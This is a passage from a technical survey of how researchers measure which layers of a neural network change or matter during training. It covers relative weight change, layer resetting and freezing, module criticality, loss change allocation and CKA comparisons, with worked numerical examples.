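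One can also compare a matrix's singular values (the factors by which it stretches its main directions) before and after training, but this comparison misses rotations. For example, rotating the 2 by 2 identity matrix by 90 degrees leaves both singular values at 1, even though the output changes for every nonzero input and the Frobenius norm of the change is 141% of the original matrix's norm.

Real models show the same problem. Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026), in *GRRR*, compared 12 series of language models before and after post-training, the stages that turn a base model into an assistant or a reasoning model. The singular values barely changed, with a cosine similarity above 0.9999 between the old and new lists in every case. Qi and colleagues then removed the part of each weight change that only strengthened or weakened existing directions. Post-training had raised average scores on mathematics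 tests by at least a point in 25 cases. In 24 of them, the model without that part scored within 4.3 points of the fully trained one. Most of the useful change was therefore in the part that does not show up in the singular values. In the other case, a small model trained on the outputs of a much larger one, the score fell by 20.3 points.

Another option is to count the weights that moved. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) counts a weight as changed if

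|after − before| > 0.001 × max(|before|, |after|).

The count doesn't reflect how far a weight moved beyond the threshold. It also depends on the number format. Many developers store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which neighbouring values are about 0.4% to 0.8% apart. In that format, the count is the number of weights whose stored value changed.

An update that changes few weights can still affect many directions. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) found that reinforcement learning gave all layers similarly sparse updates, but that these had full rank. For example, an update to the diagonal of a 4096 by 4096 matrix changes only 0.02% of the weights but can affect every input direction.

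The result also depends on the starting point. A weight that swings back and forth can move a lot yet end up near where it began, so adding up the changes from each pass through the data can give a very different answer from comparing the first and last copies. The size of the weights also changes during training, so the same absolute change is a different percentage depending on which copy's norm it is divided by. In the language models that *Diffract* (2026) examined, both norms peaked at around 100 billion tokens of pretraining and then fell.

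### Early layers or late layers?

Two early studies found nearly opposite patterns in where weights change most. In *Investigating Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Layer-Wise Weight Change*, Agrawal, Tendle and colleagues (2020) trained three image networks on four datasets for 150 passes through the data. After each pass, they divided the sum of the absolute changes in a layer's weights by the sum of those weights' absolute values one pass earlier. They averaged the results over five random starts and concluded that later layers generally change more than earlier ones.

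Their detailed results are more mixed. The table shows which part of each network had the largest relative change. Fashion-MNIST consists of small pictures of clothing.

| Network | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Third of four blocks | Third block | Third and fourth blocks | Fourth block |
| VGG-19 | Middle | Middle | Middle | Middle and late |
| AlexNet | Late | Late | Middle | Late |

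For VGG-19 on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the late layers changed least. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that networks make more use of their late layers on harder tasks. *WeightScale* (Agrawal, Tendle and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up on deeper networks, again reported that task difficulty affects the deeper layers. AlexNet doesn't fit this explanation, because its late layers changed most on MNIST, the easiest dataset. However, its learning rate was 0.1 on MNIST and 0.001 on CIFAR-10, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the task from that of the learning rate. At a constant learning rate, weights also keep jittering after a layer has stopped improving, and a measure taken after every pass includes that jitter.

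Li and Banerjee (2021), in *Experiments with Rich Regime Training for Deep Learning*, concluded instead that most of the "active" weights lie near the input, especially in wide networks. To locate these weights, they computed every weight's gradient after each pass through 10,000 MNIST images and counted how often it was among the largest 1%, 10% or 30% in the whole network. In narrow networks, the active weights were spread over all the layers. In wide networks, they were concentrated in the first layer, and also in the last layer if the network was fully connected.

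This map shows gradients, and a large gradient does not necessarily produce a large movement. Li and Banerjee trained their MNIST networks with Adam, an optimizer that divides each weight's gradient by its typical recent size, which largely evens out the step sizes. They also measured how far each weight moved from its starting value, but they used those distances to choose which weights to reset rather than to map the layers.

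Width alone could produce much of their pattern. They drew each layer's initial weights with a variance of about 1/(inputs + outputs). If the hidden layers have n neurons and n is large, the weights are about 1/√n in every layer. The hidden activations are also about 1/√n, because each neuron in the first hidden layer adds up a fixed number of pixels, however wide the network is. The error signal at each hidden neuron is about 1/√n as well, since it has passed back through the output weights. A weight's gradient is the activation coming into it times the error signal at its output:

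| Layer | Incoming activation | Error signal | Gradient per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1/√n | 1/√n |
| Middle | 1/√n | 1/√n | 1/n |
| Last | 1/√n | 1 | 1/√n |

At a width of 10,000, the gradient of a typical weight in a middle layer therefore starts out 100 times smaller than that of one in the first or last layer. But a middle layer of width n has n² weights, so the norm of its whole gradient is about √(n²) × 1/n = 1, which doesn't shrink with width, and ranking single weights doesn't show this.

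Dividing by the size of the weights can favour the late layers instead. In VGG-19, each neuron in the first layer has 27 inputs (3 by 3 pixels in three colours), while each neuron in the last convolutional layers has 4,608. If initial weights have the common size of about 1/√(number of inputs), they start about 13 times larger in the first layer, so the same movement per weight is a relative change about 13 times larger in the last convolutional layers.

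Both studies used MNIST, so the task can't explain their disagreement. Architecture plays some part, because Agrawal and colleagues' three networks gave different results on the same images. The studies probably reached opposite conclusions mainly because they used different measures, but neither applied both measures to the same network.

### From weight change to representation change

A relative weight change would be more informative if one could convert it into a change in representation. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay May Matter More Than μP for Learning Rate Transfer*, measured the conversion factor while training language models of the LLaMA type. For a layer with weights W and a batch of inputs X, the output before any nonlinearity is Y = WX, and a training step that changes the weights by ΔW changes the output by ΔY = ΔW X. This counts only the layer's own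 contribution, because X stays fixed. Then

‖ΔY‖/‖Y‖ = (α_ΔW / α_W) × ‖ΔW‖/‖W‖,

with

α_ΔW = ‖ΔW X‖ / (‖ΔW‖ ‖X‖) and α_W = ‖WX‖ / (‖W‖ ‖X‖).

All the norms are Frobenius norms. The quantity α_ΔW measures how well the update lines up with the inputs, and α_W measures this for the existing weights. Their quotient, the alignment ratio, is the conversion factor.

μP assumes that updates stay about as well aligned with the inputs as in the rank-one example, while the weights stay as poorly aligned as random ones. For a layer with C inputs, the ratio would then be about √C, or 45 for 2,048 inputs. Kosson and colleagues found that the ratio does depend on width at the start but soon falls to about 1, where a 1% update changes the output by only about 1%.

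This is partly because each update combines the gradients of many tokens. A token's own gradient is aligned with its input, but the other tokens' gradients add interference. If these gradients are unrelated, the interference is about √(B/C) times as large as the token's own contribution, where B is the number of tokens in the batch and C is the layer's number of inputs. The experiments used about a million tokens per batch, so for a layer with 2,048 inputs the interference would be about 23 times as large. Early in training, the gradients of different tokens tend to point in similar directions, which keeps the update well aligned. α_ΔW falls as their directions diverge.

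Kosson and colleagues summarize this with a simple model of one neuron:

α_ΔW ≈ √(1/C + 1/B + s/(1+s)),

where s is the squared size of the average gradient divided by the average squared deviation from it. With the same batch and 2,048 inputs, α_ΔW is about 0.71 when s = 1, 0.10 when s = 0.01 and 0.02 when s = 0.

The alignment of the weights can also change. After enough training, W consists mostly of accumulated updates, with little left of its random starting values. If past updates line up with the inputs about as well as the current one does, the ratio between α_W and α_ΔW is close to 1. Weight decay removes the starting values faster, but the ratio also fell to about 1 in runs without it.

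The same relative weight change can change the representation by different amounts, even within one layer. With AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, the relative update size also tends to settle at a level that depends on the learning rate and decay strength, whatever the layer is learning. Kosson and colleagues plot single representative layers and one training step at a time, so their results don't show which layers changed most over a whole run.

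### Rescaling weights without changing the function

Multiplying all of a neuron's incoming weights in a ReLU network by a positive constant and dividing its outgoing weights by the same constant doesn't change the network's function. Kosson and colleagues prefer relative weight changes over absolute ones partly for this reason. Multiplying a layer's initial and trained weights by 10 makes its absolute weight change ten times larger but leaves its relative change the same.

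This protection fails when each neuron has its own constant. Suppose a layer has two neurons, A and B. B's incoming weights have length 1 and don't change, while A's change by half their length. The table shows the effect of rescaling A's incoming weights and adjusting its outgoing weights to compensate.

| Initial length of A's weights | Change in A's weights | Relative change of the layer |
|---|---|---|
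| 0.1 | 0.05 | 5% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 35% |
| 10 | 5 | 50% |

The three networks compute the same function as each other, both before and after training. Relative weight change therefore depends on how a network divides its scale between layers as well as on what it computes.

The scales also affect what each neuron learns. Wang (2026), in *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks*, trained eight hidden neurons to imitate a single fixed "teacher" neuron. All eight started with the same direction of incoming weights and made the same contribution to the output. In one version, every neuron had short incoming weights and a large output weight, and all eight turned to the teacher's direction and shared the feature equally. In the other version, only one neuron had these scales, and the other seven had long incoming weights and small output weights. That one neuron learned the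 feature, and the contributions of the other seven vanished. Both networks ended with the same predictions.

A large output weight increases the gradient on a neuron's incoming weights, and a short incoming weight vector needs less movement to change direction. In Wang's setting, the fast neuron started with incoming weights of length about 0.022 and an output weight of about 5.7, while the slow neurons started with these values swapped. For the same prediction error, the fast neuron's direction turned about 65,000 times as fast. Once the fast neuron had fitted the teacher, too little error remained to turn the slow neurons.

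Wang doesn't report relative weight changes, but one can work them out from the formulas. Suppose the neurons start at 60 degrees to the teacher. When all eight neurons are fast, each weight vector keeps its length and turns by 60 degrees, so the layer's relative change is 100%. In the mixed network, one short vector moves and seven long ones stay almost still, so the relative change is only about 1%. Yet the two networks compute the same function as each other at the start of training and again at the end.

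In a second test with two teachers, Wang gave the eight neurons different starting directions and changed only which two had the fast scales. That choice determined which neurons learned the two features in all 20 random starts, provided each fast neuron began near a different teacher. The networks were very small, with one hidden layer, so the size of the effect in large models is unknown, but the tests show that a relative weight change of 1% can accompany the same learning as one of 100%.

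### Crediting each layer with part of the fall in loss

In 2019, Lan, Liu and colleagues, in *LCA*, proposed measuring how much each weight's movement helped. Their method, Loss Change Allocation, multiplies each weight's movement in a training step by the slope of the loss with respect to that weight:

change in loss ≈ Σ_i (∂𝓛/∂θ_i) × Δθ_i.

Each term is one weight's share of the change in loss. If the slope is −2 and the weight increases by 0.1, its share is −0.2, a fall in loss. A weight that moves where the slope is zero has a share of zero, however far it moves. Adding up the shares of a layer's weights over all steps gives the layer's total contribution, and the contributions of all layers add up to the total change in loss.

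The approximation is poor when the slope changes during a step. For the loss w², a step from w = 1 to w = 0.5 lowers the loss by 0.75, but the formula gives 2 × 0.5 = 1. Lan and colleagues therefore average the slopes at the start, middle and end of the step with weights of 1, 4 and 1. The average here is (2 + 4 × 1.5 + 1)/6 = 1.5, and multiplying it by the step length of 0.5 gives exactly 0.75. They subdivide steps further until the error in each is below 0.001.

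Loss Change Allocation also avoids the rescaling problem if the network passes through the same sequence of functions during training. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by ten makes their movements ten times larger and the slopes of the loss with respect to them ten times smaller, so the products stay the same. Rescaling the weights before training can still change each layer's share of the loss change, because training then passes through different functions.

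Lan and colleagues tested a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10. In ten runs, the movements of the first and last layers raised the training loss overall, while those of every other layer lowered it. With infinitely small steps of plain gradient descent, no layer could raise the loss, so the effect must come from aspects of real training such as noise, step size and momentum (which adds past gradients to each step). They suspected that the last layer's updates lagged behind. When they reduced its momentum so that it used more recent gradients, it began to lower the loss, but neighbouring layers then began to raise it. Other networks behaved differently, and in two small MNIST networks every layer lowered the loss.

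As the transfer of credit between neighbours suggests, a layer can form a feature that later layers need and still receive little credit for it. Suppose the loss is 1 − w₁w₂ and both weights go from 0 to 1, so the loss falls from 1 to 0. If w₁ moves first, the slope with respect to w₁ is zero throughout its movement because w₂ is still 0, so w₂ gets all the credit. The reverse happens if w₂ moves first, even though the loss falls only if both weights move.

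The method also takes a lot of computation, since it requires gradients over the full training set at every step. Lan and colleagues applied it only to small image networks. They used the training loss, so we can't tell from the shares whether a layer was memorizing examples or learning something that generalizes.

### Weight change in language models

For language models, recent measurements mostly cover fine-tuning. In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) measured how far each layer's attention weights moved, in absolute Frobenius distance, when they trained models on example answers. In OLMo2-13B, an open model with 13 billion weights, the distance was about 0.05 in the early layers and rose after the midpoint to over 0.10 in the last layer. They didn't divide the distance by the size of the weights, and they left out the feedforward weights,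 which make up most of each block. Layers whose weights moved further also had larger changes in their activations, with a correlation of −0.79 between weight change and the similarity of the old and new activations. But changes in earlier layers also alter the activations of later ones, which could account for part of that correlation.

The layers that moved most were not the best ones to train on their own. Zhao and colleagues added a roughly fixed number of trainable weights to different parts of the models and tested them on grade-school math problems. In the 7-billion-weight version of OLMo2, adapting one middle fifth of the layers gave 37.5% accuracy, compared with 28% for spreading the new weights over all layers. In the 1-billion-weight version, adapting only the last fifth gave 13.5%, compared with 19% for all layers.

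The amount of change also depends on the training method. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* applied its 0.001 threshold for weight change to each layer of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B. Both models learned to predict the outcome of an action, either by copying recorded outcomes or through reinforcement learning. Copying changed a much larger share of the weights and caused more forgetting on most tests of general knowledge, mathematics and coding. This is a further reason not to treat the amount of weight change as a measure of useful learning.

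*Not How Many, But Which* (2026) separates the amount of weight change from its effect. In Qwen2.5 models trained on mathematics, it compares fine-tuning randomly chosen weights with fine-tuning weights selected for their likely influence on the output. The random weights moved about as far as the selected ones but left the models' predictions almost unchanged. Most of the selected weights were in the lower layers, yet the predictions read from each layer's activations changed most in the later layers. Measuring weight change can therefore identify layers at the opposite end of the network from those whose representations change most.

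## Resetting, freezing and removing layers

To test whether a trained network needs the change in a layer's weights, researchers can undo that change, leave every other layer as it is after training, and measure the error again without retraining. This is more direct than measuring how far the weights moved, which doesn't show this. Researchers also use three related tests to answer different questions.

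| Intervention | Procedure | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Resetting | After training, put back the layer's own initial weights | Does the trained network need the change in this layer's weights? |
| Re-randomizing | After training, draw new random weights in the same way as the initial ones | Does the trained network need this layer's particular weights, including whatever remains of the initial ones? |
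| Freezing | Keep the layer at its initial weights throughout training | Can the other layers learn the task if this one never changes? |
| Removing | Take the layer out, before or after training | Does the network need a layer here at all? |

A large rise in error after resetting a layer doesn't prove that the layer learned a new feature. In the three-weight toy network, the middle weight halved during training, but this only cancelled the change in the first weight, so the middle activation stayed at x. Resetting the middle weight still doubles the output, from 2x to 4x.

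### Critical and ambient layers

*Are All Layers Created Equal?* (Zhang, Bengio and Singer, 2019) introduced resetting and re-randomizing single layers. The paper calls a layer "ambient" if the intervention barely changes the test error, and "critical" otherwise. It sets no cut-off between the two because the contrast in its results was usually sharp.

The first experiment used a network with three hidden layers of 256 neurons and a final classifier, trained on MNIST. Resetting the first layer to its initial weights severely reduced accuracy, while resetting any one of the later layers had little effect. But replacing any single layer's weights with new random ones reduced accuracy to chance. The network therefore didn't need the training of any one later layer, but it did need that layer's initial weights, because the other layers had learned to work with those particular random values.

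Zhang and colleagues measured the typical change per weight in each layer and the largest change of any single weight, and neither obviously matched the pattern of sensitivity across layers. They also considered whether the pattern arose because gradients grow on their way back to the first layer. In that case sensitivity should fall gradually with depth, but it dropped sharply after the first layer.

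Later layers withstood resets better in wider networks, and the same happened on CIFAR-10, though less clearly. The critical layers were also near the input in VGG networks, but in ResNets the critical blocks were spread through the network. A ResNet consists of several stages, and the first block of each stage changes the size of the representation, so its residual path cannot simply copy the input. Within each stage, the pattern resembled that of a small VGG network. Residual blocks that withstood a reset also withstood new random weights, whereas the final classifier withstood only the reset.

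The table gives test errors in percent. For the "one block reset" column, Zhang and colleagues reset one block at a time and averaged the errors over all blocks except the first in each stage. For the "blocks removed" and "blocks frozen" columns, they removed or froze all of those blocks together before training.

| Data and network | Intact | Blocks removed | Blocks frozen | One block reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
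| CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | 8.40 | 9.23 | 11.74 | 9.77 ± 1.38 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet101 | 8.53 | 9.23 | 9.21 | 8.87 ± 0.50 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet152 | 8.54 | 9.23 | 9.17 | 8.74 ± 0.39 |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 34.74 | 41.50 | 44.36 | 38.54 ± 5.36 |
| ImageNet, ResNet101 | 32.78 | 41.50 | 36.03 | 33.84 ± 2.10 |
| ImageNet, ResNet152 | 31.74 | 41.50 | 35.75 | 32.42 ± 1.55 |

The three networks differ only in the number of blocks per stage, so keeping just the first block of each stage leaves the same network, with the same error on each dataset. In the standard designs, keeping only these blocks removes 12 of 16 blocks from ResNet50 and 46 of 50 from ResNet152.

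On CIFAR-10, removing those 46 blocks raised the error by only 0.69 points. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, removing them raised the error of ResNet152 by almost 10 points, while freezing them at random weights raised it by only 4. Blocks with random weights can therefore help a network without learning anything. ResNet50 is an exception, since it did worse on both datasets with frozen blocks than with the blocks removed.

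The ImageNet results for ResNet152 also show that single resets can be misleading. Resetting one block lowered accuracy by 0.68 points on average, but preventing all 46 blocks from learning lowered it by 4.01, even though the remaining layers could adapt during training.

Zhang and colleagues trained these networks without weight decay or batch normalization, which rescales activations using averages over a batch. Adding both lowered ResNet50's ImageNet error from 34.8% to 25.0%. The layers still differed markedly under these usual settings. But in some of those networks, resetting a layer to the weights it had after the first pass through the data reduced accuracy more than resetting it to its initial weights. On CIFAR-10, the weights of those layers had moved far from their initial values in the first pass and later moved part of the way back.

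### Why single resets do not add up

Zhang and colleagues trained a network with five hidden layers on MNIST. Resetting any single layer after the first did little damage, but resetting all of those layers together made the network fail. Resetting alternate layers did much less damage. By choosing layers carefully, they could reset up to about half of a network at once without making it fail.

The linear approximation shows how this can happen. In lazy training, the output is roughly

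f(x) ≈ f₀(x) + c₁(x) + … + c_L(x),

where f₀ is the untrained network's output and c_ℓ is the part due to the change in layer ℓ's weights. Resetting layer ℓ removes c_ℓ and leaves the other terms alone. Suppose that before training the correct class trails the best wrong one by 4 points, and that each of ten layers adds 1 point. The correct class then leads by 6. After any single reset it still leads by 5, so the answer doesn't change and every layer looks ambient. Yet the network needs at least five of the ten changes to get the answer right. Measuring the lead or the loss instead of accuracy would expose each layer's share.

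In rich training, the effects of resets can also compound. Each reset changes the input to the next layer, and later layers may tolerate one change but not several in a row. This could explain why resetting alternate layers is safer, since a trained layer follows each reset layer.

A harmless single reset therefore shows only that the network can do without one layer's change while all the other layers keep theirs, so the layer may still have learned something. Zhang and colleagues propose that if a fraction ρ of the weights can go back to their random initial values with little loss, one can leave those weights out when counting the network's parameters, which gives a tighter bound on its test error. This argument requires resetting the whole fraction together, so it depends on the results of joint resets.

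Freezing layers disrupts a network less than resetting them jointly, because the other layers can adapt. Li and Banerjee trained only the first and last layers of a small VGG network on MNIST and of a larger one on CIFAR-10, and both generalized as well as fully trained networks. Training only the last layers was faster but gave worse results. The networks could learn these tasks without training their middle layers, but those layers may still have learned something useful when the researchers trained every layer.

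### Module criticality

Fully resetting a layer gives a single number, which doesn't show how much of the layer's change the network needs. Chatterji, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2019), in *The intriguing role of module criticality in the generalization of deep networks*, therefore moved each layer gradually back toward its initial weights. They tested modules, meaning single convolutions or linear layers, whereas Zhang and colleagues had reset whole residual blocks. In ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, one convolution in the second stage was critical, while most others could be returned fully to their initial weights with little effect. The pattern was similar with a different optimizer and a different way of choosing the initial weights.

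Write θ₀ for a module's initial weights and θ_F for its final ones. The points on the straight line between them are

θ(α) = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ_F,

so α = 1 is the trained module and α = 0 is the fully reset one. At each point, one can also add random noise of standard deviation σ to the weights. Module criticality is

μ = min α² ‖θ_F − θ₀‖² / σ²,

where the minimum is over all α and σ between 0 and 1 that keep the average training error below a chosen threshold. A module scores low if it can return close to its initial weights and tolerate a lot of noise there.

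For example, suppose two modules have each moved a distance of 10, so distance alone would rate them the same. The error stays low with the first module at α = 0.2 and noise of 0.05, so its criticality is at most 0.04 × 100 / 0.0025 = 1,600. If the second module's minimum is at α = 0.9 and noise of 0.01, its criticality is 0.81 × 100 / 0.0001 = 810,000. In ResNet-18, neither the spectral norm of a module's weight change nor its list of singular values distinguished critical modules from the rest.

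Chatterji and colleagues developed the measure mainly to predict generalization. They added up the criticality of the modules in each of nine architectures and compared the resulting ranking with the gap between training and test error. On CIFAR-10, criticality put 28 of the 36 pairs of architectures in the right order, a rank correlation of 0.55. A similar sum that allowed for noise but not for moving back towards the initial weights reached 0.42. Fourteen of the 36 pairs consisted of a fully connected network and a convolutional one, whose gaps differed enormously. Among the other 22 pairs, criticality ranked 14 correctly.

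Criticality includes the squared distance a module moved, which is a drawback when using it to find the layers that learned. If two modules have the same α and σ but one moved twice as far, that one scores four times as high. Criticality is also computed by moving one module at a time, so it can miss redundancy, as a single reset can.

### Resets that depend on distance or data

Li and Banerjee reset individual weights instead of whole layers, choosing the weights across the network that had moved furthest. In fully connected networks trained on 10,000 MNIST images, resetting just 0.1% of the weights noticeably reduced test accuracy. Accuracy was usually lowest when they reset about 10%. In a two-layer network with 100,000 hidden neurons, resetting the 90% of weights that had moved least preserved nearly all the accuracy.

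Distance therefore predicts sensitivity better here than it did for whole layers. This is partly built into the test, since resetting the weights that moved furthest makes the largest possible change for a given number of weights. When Li and Banerjee reset more than about 10% of the weights, accuracy in the wide networks partly recovered, approaching that of the untrained network. A partly reset network can be less accurate than an untrained one, so some of the damage must come from the mismatch between reset and trained weights. Losing everything the network had learned would only return it to its untrained accuracy.

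The result of a reset also depends on the data used to measure the error. In *With Greater Distance Comes Worse Performance*, Wang and Yang (2022) trained five-layer fully connected networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 after shuffling some of the labels. They defined a layer's contribution as the increase in loss when that layer was reset. When few labels were wrong, the deeper layers of sufficiently wide networks contributed little to fitting the training data. These layers contributed more as more labels were randomized and the network had to memorize them.

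On test data, the deeper layers usually had a negative contribution, so resetting them lowered the loss. What these layers had learned mostly didn't generalize. Wang and Yang also found that the final layers moved further in networks with a larger gap between training and test loss. This doesn't contradict the finding of Zhang and colleagues, who compared the layers within one network rather than the same layer in different networks.

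They suggest resetting the last few layers to fix overfitting. But they trained for 10,000 passes through the data, which can make a network extremely confident in its wrong answers. Resetting layers may lower the test loss by making those answers less confident without correcting them, so a lower loss alone is weak evidence that the network classifies better.

### Returning fine-tuned layers to their pretrained weights

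In fine-tuned models, researchers can reset a layer to its pretrained weights instead of its random initial weights, which tests only what fine-tuning added. Matsoukas, Haslum and colleagues (2022) did this in *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images*, using image networks trained on ImageNet and then on one of five medical tasks. In networks that started fine-tuning with all the pretrained weights, few layers were critical. In ResNet50, these were mainly the final layers and those where the size of the representation changes.

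Matsoukas and colleagues also transferred only the early part of some networks and drew the remaining weights at random, with the same mean and spread as the pretrained ones. In vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, critical layers then often appeared at the boundary between the two parts. They conclude that the network adapts quickly at the boundary instead of changing the transferred weights. A layer can therefore be critical because it connects two parts that would otherwise not work together.

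In *Specializing Without Forgetting*, Ahuja and Blevins (2026) applied the test to a language model, Gemma-3-4B. They trained it further on text in 32 languages, which improved its translation but worsened its reading comprehension. Then they reset six neighbouring layers at a time to their weights from before this training. The table shows the change in comprehension accuracy, in percentage points, and in ChrF, a translation score from 0 to 100 based on matching strings of characters. The model's 34 layers are numbered from 0.

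| Layers returned | Comprehension | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | +2.2 | +0.26 |
| 5–10 | +4.1 | +0.75 |
| 10–15 | +5.9 | −3.47 |
| 24–29 | −0.3 | −4.28 |
| 27–32 | +0.4 | −18.50 |
| 28–33 | +0.7 | −8.00 |

Translation depended heavily on the change in layers 27 to 32, but comprehension hardly did, so a comprehension test alone would be misleading. The last two rows share five of their six layers, yet the loss in translation differs by more than 10 points. Either layer 27 was especially important or the newly trained layer 33 worked badly on top of six older layers. Resetting single layers could help distinguish these explanations.

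Ahuja and Blevins also compared resetting layers with freezing them, using a separate model for each of five language families. On comprehension, the two methods gave similar accuracy, 71.2% with layers 10 to 15 reset and 71.1% with them frozen, compared with 69.6% with neither. On translation, resetting layers 5 to 10 raised the score from 44.1 to 45.2, but freezing them lowered it to 43.1. They suggest that freezing changes how the rest of the network learns, whereas resetting layers after training keeps what the other layers learned while all the layers could change. These results come from a single model, so the layer numbers may not apply to others.

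*Collapse, Repair, and Drift* (2026) describes a design for speech language models that swaps layers in both directions. For every n, it combines the first n layers of the pretrained model with the remaining layers of the fine-tuned one, and vice versa. Putting pretrained layers into the fine-tuned model tests whether the changes to those layers are necessary, while putting fine-tuned layers into the pretrained model tests whether the changes are sufficient on their own.

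Zhao and colleagues made such swaps with blocks of layers in OLMo2 and Mistral models. In OLMo2-13B, swapping the first or last fifth of the layers lowered accuracy on a broad knowledge test by 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points, and swapping middle layers raised it by 0.3. Zhao and colleagues point to a similar pattern across models and datasets, but effects of one to three questions in a thousand are too small to locate learning reliably. The last layers had moved furthest, yet swapping them hardly changed accuracy, which suggests that the distance a layer moves is a poor measure of how much its changes matter.

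Rewinding can also be partial. In *PEFT-Arena*, Huang, Peng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics using a method that rotates the pretrained weights. They found that later layers often rotated much more than early ones. They then reduced the rotations, either by adjusting each layer separately to match the least-rotated one or by using one setting for all layers.

| Version | Mathematics | General ability |
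|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 35.30% | 46.97% |
| Fine-tuned | 46.93% | 44.37% |
| Rewound layer by layer | 47.83% | 46.86% |
| Rewound uniformly, setting 0.4 | 48.10% | 47.53% |

The extra rotation in the model's later layers was evidently unnecessary. But uniform rewinding did better on both scores, so the experiment gives no reason to think the excess was in particular layers. When Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on medicine instead, rewinding layer by layer gave a better medical score but a worse general score than uniform rewinding.

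### Skipping layers in language models

Developers rarely publish the random initial weights of large language models, so researchers often skip a layer instead of resetting it, passing its input straight to the next one. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) skipped layers in Llama 3.1 70B on ten grade-school math problems. They measured how much skipping one layer changed the predicted probabilities and what each later layer added to the running total. For the later layers, they recorded the largest relative change over all tokens and problems, so that a layer with a rare but important use would still show up.

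Csordás and colleagues found that skipping a layer in the second half of the model had little effect on what later layers added, but changed the prediction for the current token about as much as skipping an earlier layer did. Skipping a second-half layer only at the earlier tokens of a text had almost no effect on the later tokens, except for a few layers near the top. They conclude that the second-half layers mainly refine the current prediction and do not compute results for later use.

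A layer can therefore look important or unimportant depending on which effect we measure. They also cite work by Gromov and colleagues, who removed half of a model's layers with little loss on a broad knowledge test but harmed its mathematics. Skipping a layer tests what it does rather than what it learned, since even an untrained block adds something to the running total. Isolating what it learned would require replacing the trained block with its initial version.

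### What low sensitivity can mean

If a network still performs well after a layer is reset, that layer may have learned nothing, other layers may make its changes unnecessary, or the residual path may carry enough information past it. Combining resetting, freezing and removal helps to distinguish these explanations.

If resetting a layer does little harm because of the residual path, giving it new random weights or removing it should also do little harm, as in many of the ResNet blocks. A block that adds a vector of length 3 to a running total of length 100 can change the next layer's input by only about 3%. In Llama 3.1 70B, the size of each layer's addition relative to the total dropped sharply around the middle of the network. The residual path cannot explain the results for the MNIST network, which had no such path and failed when its later layers were given new random weights.

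Layers are redundant with one another if resetting any one of them is harmless but resetting them together is not. To test whether a layer itself learned little, one can feed the same activations through its weights from before and after training and compare the results. If the results differ clearly but resetting the layer leaves the network's final output the same, the layer changed in a way that the network does not need.

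Chatterji and colleagues made a related comparison in ResNet-18 using CKA, which measures from 0 to 1 how similarly two representations arrange the same inputs. After they reset a non-critical module, the network's representations stayed similar to those of the intact network. When they reset a critical module, the similarity fell, though gradually. This suggests that the non-critical modules' computations had changed little during training, but the residual paths would also have kept the representations similar.

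## Comparing each layer's representation before and after training

To see whether a layer's representation changed, researchers run the same inputs through the network before and after training and record the layer's activations both times. This gives two matrices, X and Y, with one row per input and one column per neuron. Subtracting one from the other can exaggerate the change, because training may only have rotated or rescaled the activations, and the next layer's weights can compensate for both. Researchers therefore mostly use linear CKA and Procrustes distance, which ignore rotation and rescaling.

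### How the two scores work

Both scores first subtract each neuron's average from its column. With Frobenius norms throughout, linear CKA is then

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖).

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed CKA for comparing networks. They point out that its numerator equals the sum, over all pairs of inputs, of the pair's inner product in X times its inner product in Y. CKA therefore compares how similar the inputs are to each other in X with how similar they are in Y. It is 1 if the two representations arrange the inputs in the same way, and 0 if the activations in X and Y are uncorrelated.

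Procrustes distance divides each matrix by its norm, rotates one to match the other as closely as possible, and measures the remaining difference:

d(X, Y) = min_R ‖X/‖X‖ − (Y/‖Y‖)R‖,

where R can be any rotation or reflection. The distance is 0 for representations that match perfectly and √2, or about 1.41, for representations with nothing in common.

For example, suppose a layer has two neurons, and before training its activations for four inputs are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). If training doubles the first neuron's activations, XᵀX has 2 and 2 on its diagonal, YᵀY has 8 and 2, and YᵀX has 4 and 2. All other entries are zero, so

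CKA = (4² + 2²) / (√(2² + 2²) × √(8² + 2²)) = 20/23.3 = 0.86.

For the Procrustes distance, the norms are 2 and √10. No rotation improves the match, and the remaining difference is 0.32. The table also shows three other changes to the same layer.

| Change during training | CKA | Procrustes distance |
|---|---|---|
| All activations rotate by 90 degrees | 1 | 0 |
| All activations become ten times larger | 1 | 0 |
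| The first neuron's activations double | 0.86 | 0.32 |
| The second neuron becomes silent | 0.71 | 0.77 |

Both scores also stay the same when a constant is added to a neuron's activations or the neurons are reordered. They change when some directions stretch more than others, even though the next layer could undo that too. An older family of scores, based on canonical correlation analysis, is unchanged by any invertible linear transformation. Kornblith and colleagues prove that when a layer has at least as many neurons as there are input examples, these older scores in general give the same result for any two representations, which makes them useless for comparison. In their tests, CKA could match the corresponding layers of networks trained from different random starts, while the older scores could not.

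Ignoring rotations makes sense when comparing two separately trained networks, because their neurons have no common order. It is more questionable when comparing one layer before and after training, because each neuron keeps its place. For example, both scores would miss most of the change in the small network that learned positions on a ring, because its individual neurons changed but the relations between its features stayed stable.

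CKA also barely registers small changes. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) proves that for a small change, the drop in CKA is at most proportional to the square of the change. In the two-neuron layer, strengthening the first neuron by 10% lowers CKA by 0.0045 and gives a Procrustes distance of 0.048. If the neuron is strengthened by only 1%, the distance is about ten times smaller, while the drop in CKA is about a hundred times smaller.

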